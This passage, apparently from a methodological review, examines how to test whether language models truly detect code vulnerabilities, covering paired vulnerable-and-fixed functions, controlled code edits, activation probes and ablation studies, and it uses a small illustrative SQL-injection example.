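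F1 hides much of this. About 57% of the functions in the paired test are vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of 72.8%. The model trained on unrelated functions scored almost the same, at 72.7%, while the model trained on pairs scored 66.1%. Huang and colleagues describe training on unrelated functions as giving noticeably better results in such comparisons. But when the models learned to give only a verdict, training on pairs produced a larger difference between recall and the false positive rate for all five, with 5 to 11 points against 2 to 3 for training on unrelated functions.

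But training on pairs did not teach the models to recognise weaknesses in general. When the safe examples were unrelated functions, these models flagged 63% to 83% of them, about the same rate as for vulnerable functions. They may have learned what a repaired function looks like and flagged everything else. These results suggest that a detector needs to train on ordinary safe functions as well as pairs, as *PatchCon* (2026) does while giving the pairs extra weight.

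Learning to reason reduced false alarms, but mostly because the models flagged fewer functions, both vulnerable and fixed. For Llama 3.1 8B, trained on unrelated functions and tested on pairs, the false-positive rate fell from 94% to 65% and recall fell from 97% to 69%. The gap between recall and the false-positive rate rose only from 2.6 to 4.8 points, and for Qwen2.5-Coder it did not rise.

#### Patch size and harmless edits

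If models respond to how much text a fix changes, they should do better on large fixes. Huang and colleagues measured how similar each vulnerable function was to its fixed version using CodeBLEU, a score that combines matching words, syntax and data flow. For Qwen3-8B trained without reasoning, F1 rose from 50.4% on the most similar pairs to 63.1% on the least similar. Across individual functions, however, the rank correlation between similarity and performance was only −0.03 to −0.07 for the five models. The correlation was statistically detectable because there were thousands of functions, but it explains less than 1% of the variation in performance.

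Huang and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for even this weak relationship. Small fixes are harder for everyone, including human experts, because less evidence separates the two versions. The models that wrote out their reasoning showed no detectable relationship, but they did poorly on pairs of every size, so one would have been hard to see.

The researchers also made seven kinds of edit that do not change what a program does. They gave parameters and functions random names, and added comments, spaces, line breaks, unused functions and code that never runs. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for models trained to give only a verdict, and by at most about 1.1 points for those trained to reason. The verdict-only models therefore used some features unrelated to the weakness. But the figures combine all seven edits, so they do not show how much of the fall came from renaming. An edit could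 also lower F1 just by making a model flag fewer functions.

#### Errors in the written reasoning

Huang and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3.5-plus, to sort the faulty explanations into eight types. The explanations for false alarms were often wrong about the order in which code runs or about library functions. In one test of Qwen2.5-Coder, these two types of error made up 32.0% and 17.7% of the false alarms, but only 6.1% and 5.2% of the missed vulnerabilities. When DeepSeek-Coder missed a vulnerability, the most common errors were misapplying the definition of the weakness (37.0%) and mistakes about concurrency or how long an object remains in use (24.6%).

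These explanations are somewhat better evidence than those in the Sandia experiment, because the models wrote them before the verdict and could have used them to reach it. But the sorting depended on reference explanations from a model that had been given the label. If a label was wrong, the reference explanation would have justified the wrong answer, and a correct explanation would have counted as an error.

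### Undecidable pairs, wrong labels and the missing human score

The most serious objection to paired tests is that many pairs may be impossible to judge from the function alone. Risse and colleagues found that recognising the real vulnerabilities in their sample always required code from outside the function. A reader who assumes that callers pass only safe values would judge both versions safe, and would often be right to do so.

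Missing context explains some kinds of failure better than others. A reader who assumes that any argument could be hostile should judge many such pairs correctly, flagging the version that lacks a check on its argument and clearing the version that has one. But most of the API models flagged both versions of more than half the pairs. Missing context can explain that only if the fixed version still looks unsafe for another reason, such as a second unchecked argument.

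*Trusting the Tool* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by selecting PrimeVul pairs with types of weakness that are often visible within one function, such as out-of-bounds access and division by zero. It also limits functions to 150 lines. These criteria are sensible, but they don't guarantee that each case can be decided from the function alone. The TensorFlow function that Risse and colleagues used as an example of an undecidable case has a division by zero. It would be safer to have reviewers judge each pair from the function alone and keep only the pairs they agree on.

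Wrong labels also lower the highest possible score. When Ding and colleagues reviewed 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset, they confirmed that 36% of those from VulnPatchPairs, one of the five published tests that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, were vulnerable. A perfect detector could therefore be marked correct on only about a third of those pairs. PrimeVul's two labelling methods were right 86% and 92% of the time, so label errors cannot explain why the seven API models had net scores of only −0.03 to 0.14 on its pairs.

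Half of the 1,000 pairs in the larger test come from vulnerabilities that someone reproduced by running the program. If those flaws were visible in the function, a perfect detector would judge at least half of all the pairs correctly, even if every other label were wrong. The best of the 68 models judged 27% of the pairs correctly.

Nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs, so a net score of 0.2 might be close to what an expert could achieve from a single function, or far below it. The text seems to contain some usable information, because a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could often identify the vulnerable version. But that classifier learned from labelled examples, and it worked only for fixes that add code.

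A yes-or-no answer can also miss a small response to the fix. A model might give the old version a 95% probability of being vulnerable and the new one 70%, and so flag both. PatchCon's developers therefore recommend checking which version receives the higher score. Cichoń and Dmitruk did this for six open models by comparing the probability of the answer "yes" for each version. The vulnerable version had the higher probability in 45% to 55% of pairs, about what chance would give, so these models showed no sign of even a small response.

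When a model gives the same answer for a vulnerable function and its fix, the tester cannot tell from that result what the answer was based on. The model may have relied on a library name, the length of the function, a risky operation or a real flaw elsewhere in the code. To find out, the tester has to change these features one at a time.

### Pairs for naming weakness types

In all these tests, the model judges whether code is vulnerable. To test whether it can also name the weakness type, a tester could show it each version separately and ask for every type present, allowing an empty list. For the bookshop functions, a correct model would list CWE-89 for the vulnerable version but not for the fixed one.

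The same guessing rule applies, but h, the probability that the model names the labelled type in this context, replaces the flag rate. If the database library and SQL text narrow the choice to four types and the model picks one at random each time, h is 1/4. The model would then name CWE-89 (SQL injection) for the vulnerable version alone in 19% of trials, for the fixed version alone in another 19%, for both in 6% and for neither in 56%. The net score is zero, and would be even if the model strongly favoured CWE-89.

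A vulnerable function and its fix share the context that narrows the set of candidate weaknesses, so the effects of that set and of the model's habits largely cancel out when the two versions are compared. This is a great advantage over a test with only vulnerable programs, where the tester has to estimate both effects. Cues in the fix itself do not cancel out. For example, a model might drop CWE-89 (SQL injection) just because the SQL text contains a question mark.

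Testers should set the scoring rules in advance. If they accept a broader type such as CWE-943 for the vulnerable version, that type must count as a false alarm for the fixed one. Reviewers should also confirm that the fix removed every instance of the labelled type. Other types in the model's answer should not affect the score, because the function may have those weaknesses too. Recording whether the list of types changed between versions is still useful, since a model may detect a fix but misname the weakness.

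No published study appears to have run this test in full. *Calibration Without Comprehension* comes closest, with a task in which the model is given a weakness type and must say whether the code has it. On 314 pairs of Linux kernel code from before 2025, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed the suggested weakness in 98.7% of the vulnerable versions but correctly rejected it in only 0.7% of the fixed ones. GPT-4.1-mini confirmed it in only 8.0% of the vulnerable versions and rejected it in 91.1% of the fixed ones. Both were right about half the time, and neither gave any sign of checking the suggestion against the code. CodeLlama had the best result. Its recall exceeded its false positive rate by 13.6 percentage points on the 103 pairs from 2025, but by only about 3.5 points on the older ones.

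The task is easier when the tester suggests the weakness type than when the model has to name it. A harder version would use functions with two weaknesses from the same candidate set, such as a database function with both an SQL injection and a hard-coded password. The tester would repair one weakness at a time and ask the model for a new list after each repair. A model that lists whatever weaknesses are common in database code would keep naming both, while a model that follows the code should drop only the repaired one.

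## Editing the code and watching the answer

A tester who edits code can change only one feature at a time, whereas real security fixes often change several at once, as do the successive versions of functions that Weissberg and colleagues compared.

A semantics-preserving edit, such as renaming a variable, changes the surface cues but leaves the code's behaviour the same, including its weakness. A flaw-removing edit takes the weakness away and keeps as many of the cues as possible. The two kinds of edit should affect a model in opposite ways, depending on what it relies on:

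| Edit | A model that follows the code | A model that relies on the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the flaw, changes the cues | Gives the same answer | Changes its answer |
| Removes the flaw, keeps the cues | Stops naming the weakness | Gives the same answer |

A test needs both edits that preserve what the code does and edits that change it. A model that answers "CWE-89" for every program would never change its answer after a semantics-preserving edit, even though it ignores the code. Kaniewski and colleagues cite six studies in which models did worse after someone renamed variables, reordered code or changed its formatting. These results show that surface cues affect a model's answers, but not whether the flaw also affects them.

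### Four versions of one function

The bookshop function can be written in four versions, with and without the cue and with and without the flaw. Here the cue is a set of names that suggest a database. The version with both the cue and the flaw is:

```python
SQL_QUERY = "SELECT price FROM books WHERE title = "

def run_sql(db, query, values=()):
    return db.execute(query, values).fetchone()

def find_price(db, request):
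    title = request.args["title"]
    return run_sql(db, SQL_QUERY + "'" + title + "'")
```

The version with only the flaw does exactly the same thing under neutral names:

```python
LINE = "SELECT price FROM books WHERE title = "

def look_up(shelf, line, values=()):
    return shelf.execute(line, values).fetchone()

def find_price(shelf, request):
    title = request.args["title"]
    return look_up(shelf, LINE + "'" + title + "'")
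```

The tester removes the flaw from either version by changing only the last line so that it passes the title separately. In the neutral version, that line becomes `return look_up(shelf, LINE + "?", (title,))`.

The tester then measures how often the model answers "CWE-89" for each version. The table gives invented rates for one model beside those for two ideal models.

| Version | Invented model | Follows the code | Relies on the names |
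|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and flaw | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue only | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Flaw only | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of the cue is the average change in the rate when the tester adds the cue, once with the flaw present and once without it. The effect of the flaw works the same way:

- cue = [(0.95 − 0.30) + (0.80 − 0.02)] / 2 = 0.715
- flaw = [(0.95 − 0.80) + (0.30 − 0.02)] / 2 = 0.215

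The names therefore affect this model's answers more than three times as much as the flaw does. A test with only vulnerable programs and ordinary names would have given a recall of 95% and shown neither effect. Testing patched pairs would have given a net score of 0.15 but not shown what caused the wrong answers.

The flaw's effect under each set of names is also worth reporting. The flaw raises the rate by 0.28 under neutral names but only by 0.15 under database names, where the rate is already 0.80 and has little room to rise. A model that first uses the names to pick out database code and then traces the data would score 1 on flawed code with database names and 0 on the other three versions, so the average effects of the flaw and the names would both be 0.5. A model that follows the code half the time and the names the other half would have the same averages, so the averages alone could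 not distinguish the two.

Such a test needs more than one function. If it used 100 different functions and the model answered once for each version, the 95% interval for the flaw effect in this example would be about 0.215 ± 0.065, assuming the answers are independent.

#### Does renaming destroy information?

A simpler test that only replaced `sqlite3` and `execute` with invented names would hide the fact that the text reaches a database. Even a careful reader could not learn this from `look_up(shelf, line)`, so a drop in correct answers would not be evidence that a model relies on surface cues.

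The four versions above avoid this problem because the code shown includes the definition of the renamed wrapper. A reader can see from the body of `look_up` that it passes the text to `execute`, and can see that the text is SQL. The neutral version therefore contains the same facts as the other one, though they are harder to find.

Some cues remain in all four versions because SQL injection needs SQL, and removing the word `SELECT` would change the weakness. The cue effect therefore measures only the influence of the names, and the model's total reliance on database cues could be greater. A high rate for the version with neither cue nor flaw would suggest that the remaining SQL text triggers the answer.

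### Earlier tests of names and formatting

The effect of renaming variables depends heavily on the new names. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) renamed variables in the functions used to test three small models fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. On the Big-Vul dataset, the models' F1 scores were 0.36 to 0.38 with the original names and 0.32 to 0.36 with random names, but fell to between 0.18 and 0.26 with names that were common in training functions with the opposite label. The drops were smaller on a second dataset, Devign.

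A test with random names can therefore miss a strong dependence on particular names. A useful addition to the four-version test would be a version whose names suggest a different type of weakness, such as one in file handling, to see whether the model switches its answer to that type.

Rahman and colleagues also give an example of names that a tester should not change. One of their functions leaks memory because it misuses the functions `av_malloc` and `av_freep`. Those names are part of the evidence for the flaw, but the variable names `s` and `nbits` are not.

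Reformatting C code is a cleaner test than renaming, because it removes no information about what the code does. In *Broken Promises* (2023), Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues reformatted Big-Vul functions in four common styles. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on vulnerable and on safe functions, where guessing would score 50%. It fell from 94.6% to about 59% for a fine-tuned CodeT5+ model, and from 93.1% to between 57.7% and 59.0% for a second model, LineVul. Most of what these models had learned from Big-Vul therefore depended on the code's layout, which fits with the many wrong labels in that dataset.

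These models are far smaller and older than current ones, and they were trained on the datasets whose cues they picked up. The same is true of the fine-tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested with harmless edits. The results are best read as showing that the method can expose a shortcut.

### Removing the flaw and keeping the cues

In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of edit. They trained five detectors on 22,080 C and C++ files from SARD and focused on the ten most frequent weakness types, which cover 6,525 of the files. For each type they wrote a rule that describes the flaw. For example, one rule describes a program that writes n bytes to a buffer with room for fewer than n.

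In one example, a program reserves 10 bytes and then copies in ten integers, which usually take up 40 bytes. A "feature-preserving" edit reserves one byte less or copies one byte more, so the overflow remains. A "feature-eliminating" edit makes the two sizes equal. Feature-preserving edits slightly change the program's behaviour, so they aren't strictly semantics-preserving.

A good detector should keep its answer after the first kind of edit and change it after the second. The averages below come from the study's results and give each weakness type equal weight. The first column covers nine types and the second covers ten, because the researchers found no suitable flaw-keeping edit for one type.

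| Detector | Flaw kept, answer unchanged | Flaw removed, answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 98.6% | 28.1% |
| ReVeal | 98.7% | 10.1% |
| DeepDFA | 97.6% | 11.4% |
| LineVul | 100% | 0% |
| SySeVR | 93.8% | 30.3% |

On average, the detectors kept their answer in about 84% of cases where the flaw was gone. LineVul never changed its answer after any of these edits, so it has a perfect score in the first column and the worst possible score in the second. The high scores in the first column mean little because changing a size by one byte leaves nearly all the cues in place, so a detector that relied entirely on cues would do just as well.

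The second column may slightly understate how well the detectors do. The study's formula counts it as a failure to change the answer when a detector wrongly calls the original program safe and then correctly calls the repaired one safe. Reporting results only for programs that the detector first called vulnerable would avoid this.

Das and colleagues also added code that has no effect on the flaw. When they put `if(0==1) return;`, whose condition is never true, at the start of each function, DeepWukong's recall fell by 29% and ReVeal's by 21%. They found a likely reason in the training data, where the repaired code in 326 SARD files contains a similar condition, such as `if(5!=5)`. The detectors may have learned that such a line means the flaw has been fixed.

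The added condition hardly affected DeepDFA, which receives only information about how data moves through a function. But DeepDFA also changed its answer for only 11% of the programs that no longer had their flaw. A detector whose answers stay the same after harmless edits therefore does not necessarily recognise the flaw, even when its input is data flow.

The researchers checked the edits by hand in 363 of the 6,525 files, enough to show that the edits generally worked. But all five systems are specialised detectors that give a yes-or-no answer, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a current language model would name weakness types.

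Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) tested eleven language models in a related way in *SV-TrustEval-C*. They combined safe and unsafe code from the Juliet test programs in a single function and added conditions that determine which part runs, so a program can contain vulnerable lines that it never executes. They made safe and unsafe versions, as well as "impaired" ones that avoid the flaw but no longer do their original job. A model had to say which of the three a given edit produced.

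Without examples in the prompt, the models were right 32% to 45% of the time, and most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. With worked examples, Llama 3.1 405B improved from 45% to 63%. The models could write only 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, which left almost no room to trace the program before answering. Newer models that reason at length might do much better.

### Prompted models on edited programs

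In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with no extra training for the task, including DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They took 100 Juliet programs covering five weakness types and removed comments and names that gave away the label. They then applied edits from a set of 26, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. Two of the researchers marked the lines responsible for each flaw, and the edits left those lines unchanged.

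For a vulnerable program, an answer counted as correct only if it gave both the right verdict and the right root cause, which GPT-5 judged against a reference explanation. On this stricter measure, average F1 fell from 53.5% to 26.8% after the edits. The fall was smaller, from 62.0% to 47.5%, when the prompt named the weakness type to look for. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell from 69.1% to 22.9% without this hint and from 96.0% to 80.0% with it. Perhaps the hint made up for cues that the edits had removed or obscured.

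Many edits at once make a program longer and harder to follow, so a careful human reader might make more mistakes too. Lu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the unchanged flaw that any loss in performance must come from too much reliance on irrelevant features. Changing one feature at a time would help separate the two explanations.

One result shows why F1 is a poor measure here as well. With the hint, Claude Sonnet 4's F1 on the edited programs rose from 51.5% to 57.8%, and the researchers noticed that the model explicitly recognised the edits. Its recall rose from 52% to 79%, but its precision fell, and the published percentages imply that its false alarms went from 25 to 49. The model seems to have become more likely to flag strange-looking code in general.

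### A text-trained model reads syntax trees

A more drastic edit replaces the program's text with a description of its grammatical structure. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, published in April 2026, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 3,100 C and C++ examples. They tested the fine-tuned model on the same 2,740 OWASP programs as the untuned model, all written in Java. They gave the fine-tuned model each program once as ordinary text and once as a syntax tree, which shows how statements and expressions nest. The model had never trained on the trees.

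| Model | Input | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Text | 0.830 | 0.763 |
| Before fine-tuning | Tree | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned on text | Text | 0.948 | 0.866 |
| Fine-tuned on text | Tree | 0.723 | 0.583 |
| Fine-tuned on trees | Tree | 0.987 | 0.995 |

When the model trained on text was given trees instead, its false-positive rate dropped from 0.866 to 0.583. It cleared 427 of the 1,147 safe programs it had wrongly flagged when reading them as text, but wrongly flagged 53 that it had previously cleared. Chen and colleagues think fine-tuning taught the model to react to surface cues, in this case particular names and phrases in C code. They think similar phrases in safe Java code triggered the same reaction, and that the trees broke those phrases up. The model trained on trees did no better than one that flags everything, perhaps because it had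 learned cues from the trees themselves.

#### Fewer false alarms or fewer alarms?

Recall fell too, from 0.948 to 0.723. The model flagged about 91% of the programs when they were given as text and about 66% when they were given as trees. Some of the improvement could simply come from the model flagging unfamiliar input less often.

The difference between recall and the false-positive rate rose from 0.08 to 0.14, but this difference can change when a model simply flags fewer programs, even if it is no better at telling vulnerable programs from safe ones. A common way to allow for this assumes that the model gives each program a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold, and that the scores of safe and vulnerable programs form two bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, a higher threshold on the text input would have lowered recall to 0.723 and the false-positive rate to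 about 0.53, which is below the false-positive rate of 0.583 with trees. A lower flag rate could therefore account for the entire overall improvement.

The untuned model is only a partial control. It flagged nearly every tree, so trees do not make every model less likely to flag code. But the fine-tuned model may respond differently to unfamiliar input because fine-tuning changed how it answers. A better control would use the probability that the model assigns to "vulnerable". The tester could raise the threshold on text until recall matched recall on trees, then compare the false-positive rates.

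The results for individual weakness types are harder to explain by caution alone:

| Weakness | False-positive rate, text | False-positive rate, tree | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak randomness (CWE-330) | 0.771 | 0.244 | −0.527 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 0.933 | 0.526 | −0.407 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 0.935 | 0.797 | −0.138 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 0.992 | 0.888 | −0.104 |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 0.603 | 0.707 | +0.103 |

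Path traversal and SQL injection started at almost the same rate, but the rate for path traversal fell three times as much. A general increase in caution would not obviously produce that difference. Chen and colleagues think that types such as weak randomness depend more on distinctive names, while a call that runs a command is still easy to spot in the tree. Testing this would also require knowing how much recall fell for each type.

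Some evidence counts against their explanation. Names such as `Random` and `SecureRandom` remain in the tree, so the edit moved these cues but did not remove them. The researchers also measured how many words survived the conversion for each type and how much vocabulary the languages shared, but neither measure predicted which types would improve. The edit also changed length, since the trees were about four times as long as the source text.

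The rise for weak cryptography suggests that some text cues had been helping the model. Among safe programs that used the modern encryption setting AES/GCM, the false-positive rate rose from 0.10 when the model was given text to 0.475 when it was given trees, even though the trees still included the setting's name. The model had apparently used something in the surrounding text to recognise these programs as safe.

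The overall pattern also appeared in a test on 1,108 Python programs, where the false-positive rate fell from 0.858 to 0.554 and recall fell from 0.976 to 0.698. Weak randomness was again the clearest case, with a false-positive rate of 0.052 before fine-tuning, 0.562 after it, and 0.052 again when the fine-tuned model received trees. This fits the idea that fine-tuning added a shortcut and the trees disabled it. With Llama 3.1 8B on Java, the false-positive rate fell much less, from 0.983 to 0.905.

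### How edits go wrong

An edit can produce code that no programmer would write, and a model may then fail because the code is strange, whatever cues it normally relies on. To reduce this problem, Imgrund and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely each edited version is as ordinary code, and give unlikely versions less weight in the average. A simpler precaution is a control edit that is just as odd but leaves the cue alone, such as giving random names to variables unrelated to the database. Only the change in answers beyond that seen with the control edit would then count as an effect of the cue.

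Edits can also make code easier or harder to understand without changing what it does. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) used four edits to conditions and loops. It suggests that splitting a compound condition into separate branches may help models because doing so spells out the logical steps.

A more serious problem is that an edit can accidentally remove the flaw or add another. Compiling the program is not enough to catch this, since the repaired version compiles too. Lu and colleagues had two people review every edited program, and 5 of the 100 needed correction. Running the code is better where possible. For the bookshop function, the tester can search for `Gulliver's Travels`, which should break the query in the two flawed versions but not in the other two.

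Finally, a model may have trained on the same kind of edit that the test uses. *VISION* (2025) trains a detector on original functions mixed with minimally changed versions that have the opposite label. The detector trained on the best mixture judged 95.8% of such pairs correctly. It may have learned to recognise flaws, or it may have learned the typical marks of the editing procedure. Risse and Böhme, in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023), recommend testing models on different edits from those used in training. With a commercial model, the tester usually can't know which edits were in the training data. The safest approach is then to write new edits by hand for each test and keep them unpublished until the test is over.

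## Looking inside the model

Editing the code shows which features affect a model's answer, but not how the model gets from the code to that answer. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes along the way. Pelofske and colleagues called for explainability methods of this kind.

A language model splits code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The model usually has a few dozen layers, and each one revises this list. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and neurons then process each token's list separately.

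### Which tokens affected the answer

Attribution methods give each token a score for its influence on the output. One of the simplest methods measures how much the output would change if the numbers representing the token changed slightly. Attention analysis measures how much weight the attention heads give each token.

In 2023, Steenhoek and colleagues applied both methods to four small models that they had fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. They tested whether the models relied on the risky C operations from their list, such as calls to `malloc` and `strcpy`. If a function had 50 tokens in statements with these operations, they compared those tokens with the 50 highest-scoring ones. They calculated the overlap as the number of tokens in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was between 10% and 20% for both methods.

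Steenhoek and colleagues also compared the scores with buggy paths, the sequences of statements that lead to an error. The paths came from Infer, a static analysis tool whose reports also supplied the labels of the D2A dataset, so learning the paths would have helped the models predict the labels. The median overlap was below 7%. They concluded that the models focused somewhat on risky statements but had not learned the paths.

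Even the first half of that conclusion is doubtful, because the study doesn't report how much overlap would occur by chance. If risky statements contain a share f of all tokens, the same number of tokens picked at random will have an expected overlap with them of about f / (2 − f), which is 11% if f is 20% and 18% if f is 30%. Shares of this size are plausible in C code, because the list includes every addition, array access and pointer access. The measured overlap may therefore be no better than chance.

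In a further experiment, the researchers copied the risky statements to the start of the input. F1 rose in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and the overlap rose in all 16. But the researchers also counted the copies as risky statements, which increases f and therefore the overlap expected by chance.

A high overlap would not have settled the question, because a model that reacted to `strcpy` without checking any lengths would score well. Comparing a vulnerable function with its fix would be more informative. In the bookshop function, a model that follows the data should give weight to the tokens that carry `title` from the request into the query. But attribution scores are only estimates, and different tools can disagree, so an experiment that changes the activations would still have to confirm the result.

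### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, without changing the model. The simplest kind calculates a score w · a + b from the activations a. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that vulnerable functions score higher than safe ones. If the probe also works on functions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information related to the label.

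In several studies, probes identified weaknesses more accurately than the models' own answers did. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained probes for nine weakness types on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The probes were right 69% to 82% of the time, compared with 40% to 51% for the models' yes-or-no answers.

That gap is less impressive than it looks. The probes learned from about 50 to 150 labelled examples per type, while the prompts contained four. The largest model gave no usable answer in 27% of cases, which accounts for much of its 40%. The accuracies for individual types are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each was measured on about ten test functions.

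In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on Python functions with four types of weakness (path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection). Wiryadi then tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing a single function. In all five models, the probe ranked the vulnerable function above the fixed version in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' written verdicts were the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases.

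The probability that a model assigns to the answer "yes" allows a fairer comparison with the probe, because it can also rank two functions. When the models reasoned before answering, this probability ranked 45% to 58% of the pairs correctly. The probe did better for every model, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five.

Without examples or reasoning, DeepSeek-Coder 33B's probabilities ranked only 34% of the pairs correctly. This is well below chance, so the output did respond to the fixes, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the ranking would have made about 66% correct, compared with 61% for the probe. The information had therefore reached this model's output, and the probe's main advantage may have been the labelled examples that showed which direction was correct.

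### Length as a confound

Cichoń and Dmitruk checked how much of a probe's success could come from code length. Security fixes mostly add code, so picking the shorter version as the vulnerable one correctly ranks about 90% of their 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. Their probes, trained on the activations of 67 models, ranked only 76% to 83% correctly. A classifier that used word frequencies reached 73%.

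They then grouped the pairs by how much the two versions differed in length. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly in each group. The last row is a separate selection of pairs that overlaps with the other groups.

| Pairs | Number | Probe | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by less than 5% | 564 | 0.72–0.83 (median 0.78) | 0.64 |
| Lengths differ by 5% to 20% | 319 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.85 |
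| Lengths differ by more than 20% | 117 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| The fix removed code | 125 | 0.41–0.64 (median 0.55) | 0.45 |

The first row is the best evidence that the activations contain information beyond length and vocabulary, because the probe beats word frequencies by 14 points. But in the last row, where the fix removes code, the probe scores only 0.55, which is well within the range of guessing for 125 pairs. A probe that detected the flaw itself should work there too, so this one has more likely learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add, such as checks.

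Two further controls would help. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained the probe on all pairs, including those where length is a useful cue, so training it only on pairs of similar length would be a stricter test. They also did not try a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. If that probe worked equally well, it would be using information in the text rather than anything the model had learned.

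Wiryadi reports no length check for the 147 Python pairs. If those fixes also tend to add code, the length rule might beat the probe there too. For four of the five models, the probe used each activation's highest value anywhere in the function. A longer function has more tokens and so more chances to reach a high value, which makes length easy for such a probe to detect.

Length is less of a problem when a detector judges each function separately. Functions differ in length far more than a typical fix changes them, so a cutoff such as "vulnerable if under 40 lines" would separate the two versions in only a few pairs. *Reva* judges functions separately. Its accuracy with GLM-5.3-Flash was 60.0% on PrimeVul's held-out test pairs (a net score of 20 points), lower than in cross-validation. The probe was still 7 to 9 points more accurate on the same prompts than the direct verdicts of the three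 models *Reva* was tried with.

Reva's developers also used one of the models to test which parts of the system mattered. Removing everything from the prompt except the function lowered performance by only 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Replacing the probe's weighting of the tokens with a plain average lowered it by 4.2 points, so the useful information seems to lie in a few tokens. Those tokens could be part of the flaw or part of the kind of check that fixes typically add. A word-frequency baseline would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study does not include one.

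### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A probe can learn to solve a task from the words in the input, even if the model has not computed the answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which the probe has to learn. Because the labels are random, the model cannot have computed them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

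Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 80% on the real task and 75% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 80% is weak evidence about the model. If it scored 55% on the control task instead, its selectivity would be 25 points, and the 80% would be much better evidence.

For code, a control task could give each library function, such as `strcpy` or `execute`, a random label, and give each program the label of the first library function it calls. If a probe learned these labels as easily as the real ones, it could have learned the real ones through a rule such as "code that calls `strcpy` is vulnerable".

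Shuffling the labels among the training programs checks for errors in the procedure, such as test programs leaking into the training data. With shuffled labels there is no rule to learn, so the probe should score about 0.50 on new programs, and a higher score would suggest an error. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes scored 0.42 to 0.50 after shuffling, so there was no sign of such a leak. This does not rule out reliance on function names or length, because shuffling also breaks the link between those cues and the labels.

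### Why readable information may go unused

Activations can contain much information that has no effect on the model's answer. For instance, a probe could probably detect whether a function uses tabs or spaces, but that would not mean the model's answer depends on indentation.

Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes ranked pairs about equally well using the activations of Qwen3-1.7B (0.81) and Qwen3-14B (0.82), but the models' own verdicts had net scores of 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger. The information the probes use therefore does not explain why the larger model gives better verdicts.

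Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared how well a probe can read information from part of a model with how much that part affects the model's output, though they studied models that write code. They collected safe and vulnerable solutions to the same Python tasks from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads. For each head, they measured how well a probe could distinguish the two kinds of solution. They then switched off, one at a time, the 256 heads where probes worked best and measured how much the model's preference for the safe solution changed.

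The rank correlation between a head's probe accuracy and its influence was close to zero for all five weakness types (−0.07 to +0.02). The most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th for probe accuracy, depending on the type, so picking a few heads by probe accuracy would have missed it every time. The correlation might be higher across all 1,024 heads, because Yan and Yao tested only those that were easiest to probe.

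### Switching off heads and neurons

A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by switching off one component at a time (ablation) and observing what changes.

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, searched for the circuit that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers, uses to judge whether code is vulnerable. They gave the model 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. Using only the functions it classified correctly, they compared how concentrated each head's attention was in vulnerable and safe code.

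All five top-ranked heads had more concentrated attention in safe functions. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them "safety detectors". In their account, the model recognises safe patterns such as bounds checks, and classifies code as vulnerable when it finds none.

Length could explain this result more simply. A head's attention weights add up to 1 across the tokens, so each token tends to get less weight in a longer function. If the vulnerable functions were longer, most heads would look like safety detectors. The study does not report matching the functions for length, and another of its results suggests that their lengths differed greatly. Its counts of active values per layer range from about 25,000 to 220,000 for vulnerable functions and from 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Each token has only 2,304 activations per layer, so these counts almost certainly add up many tokens, and longer functions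 would produce higher counts.

#### What the ablations changed

The researchers then ablated several components and recorded how many correct answers remained:

| Component switched off | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Safe functions still cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
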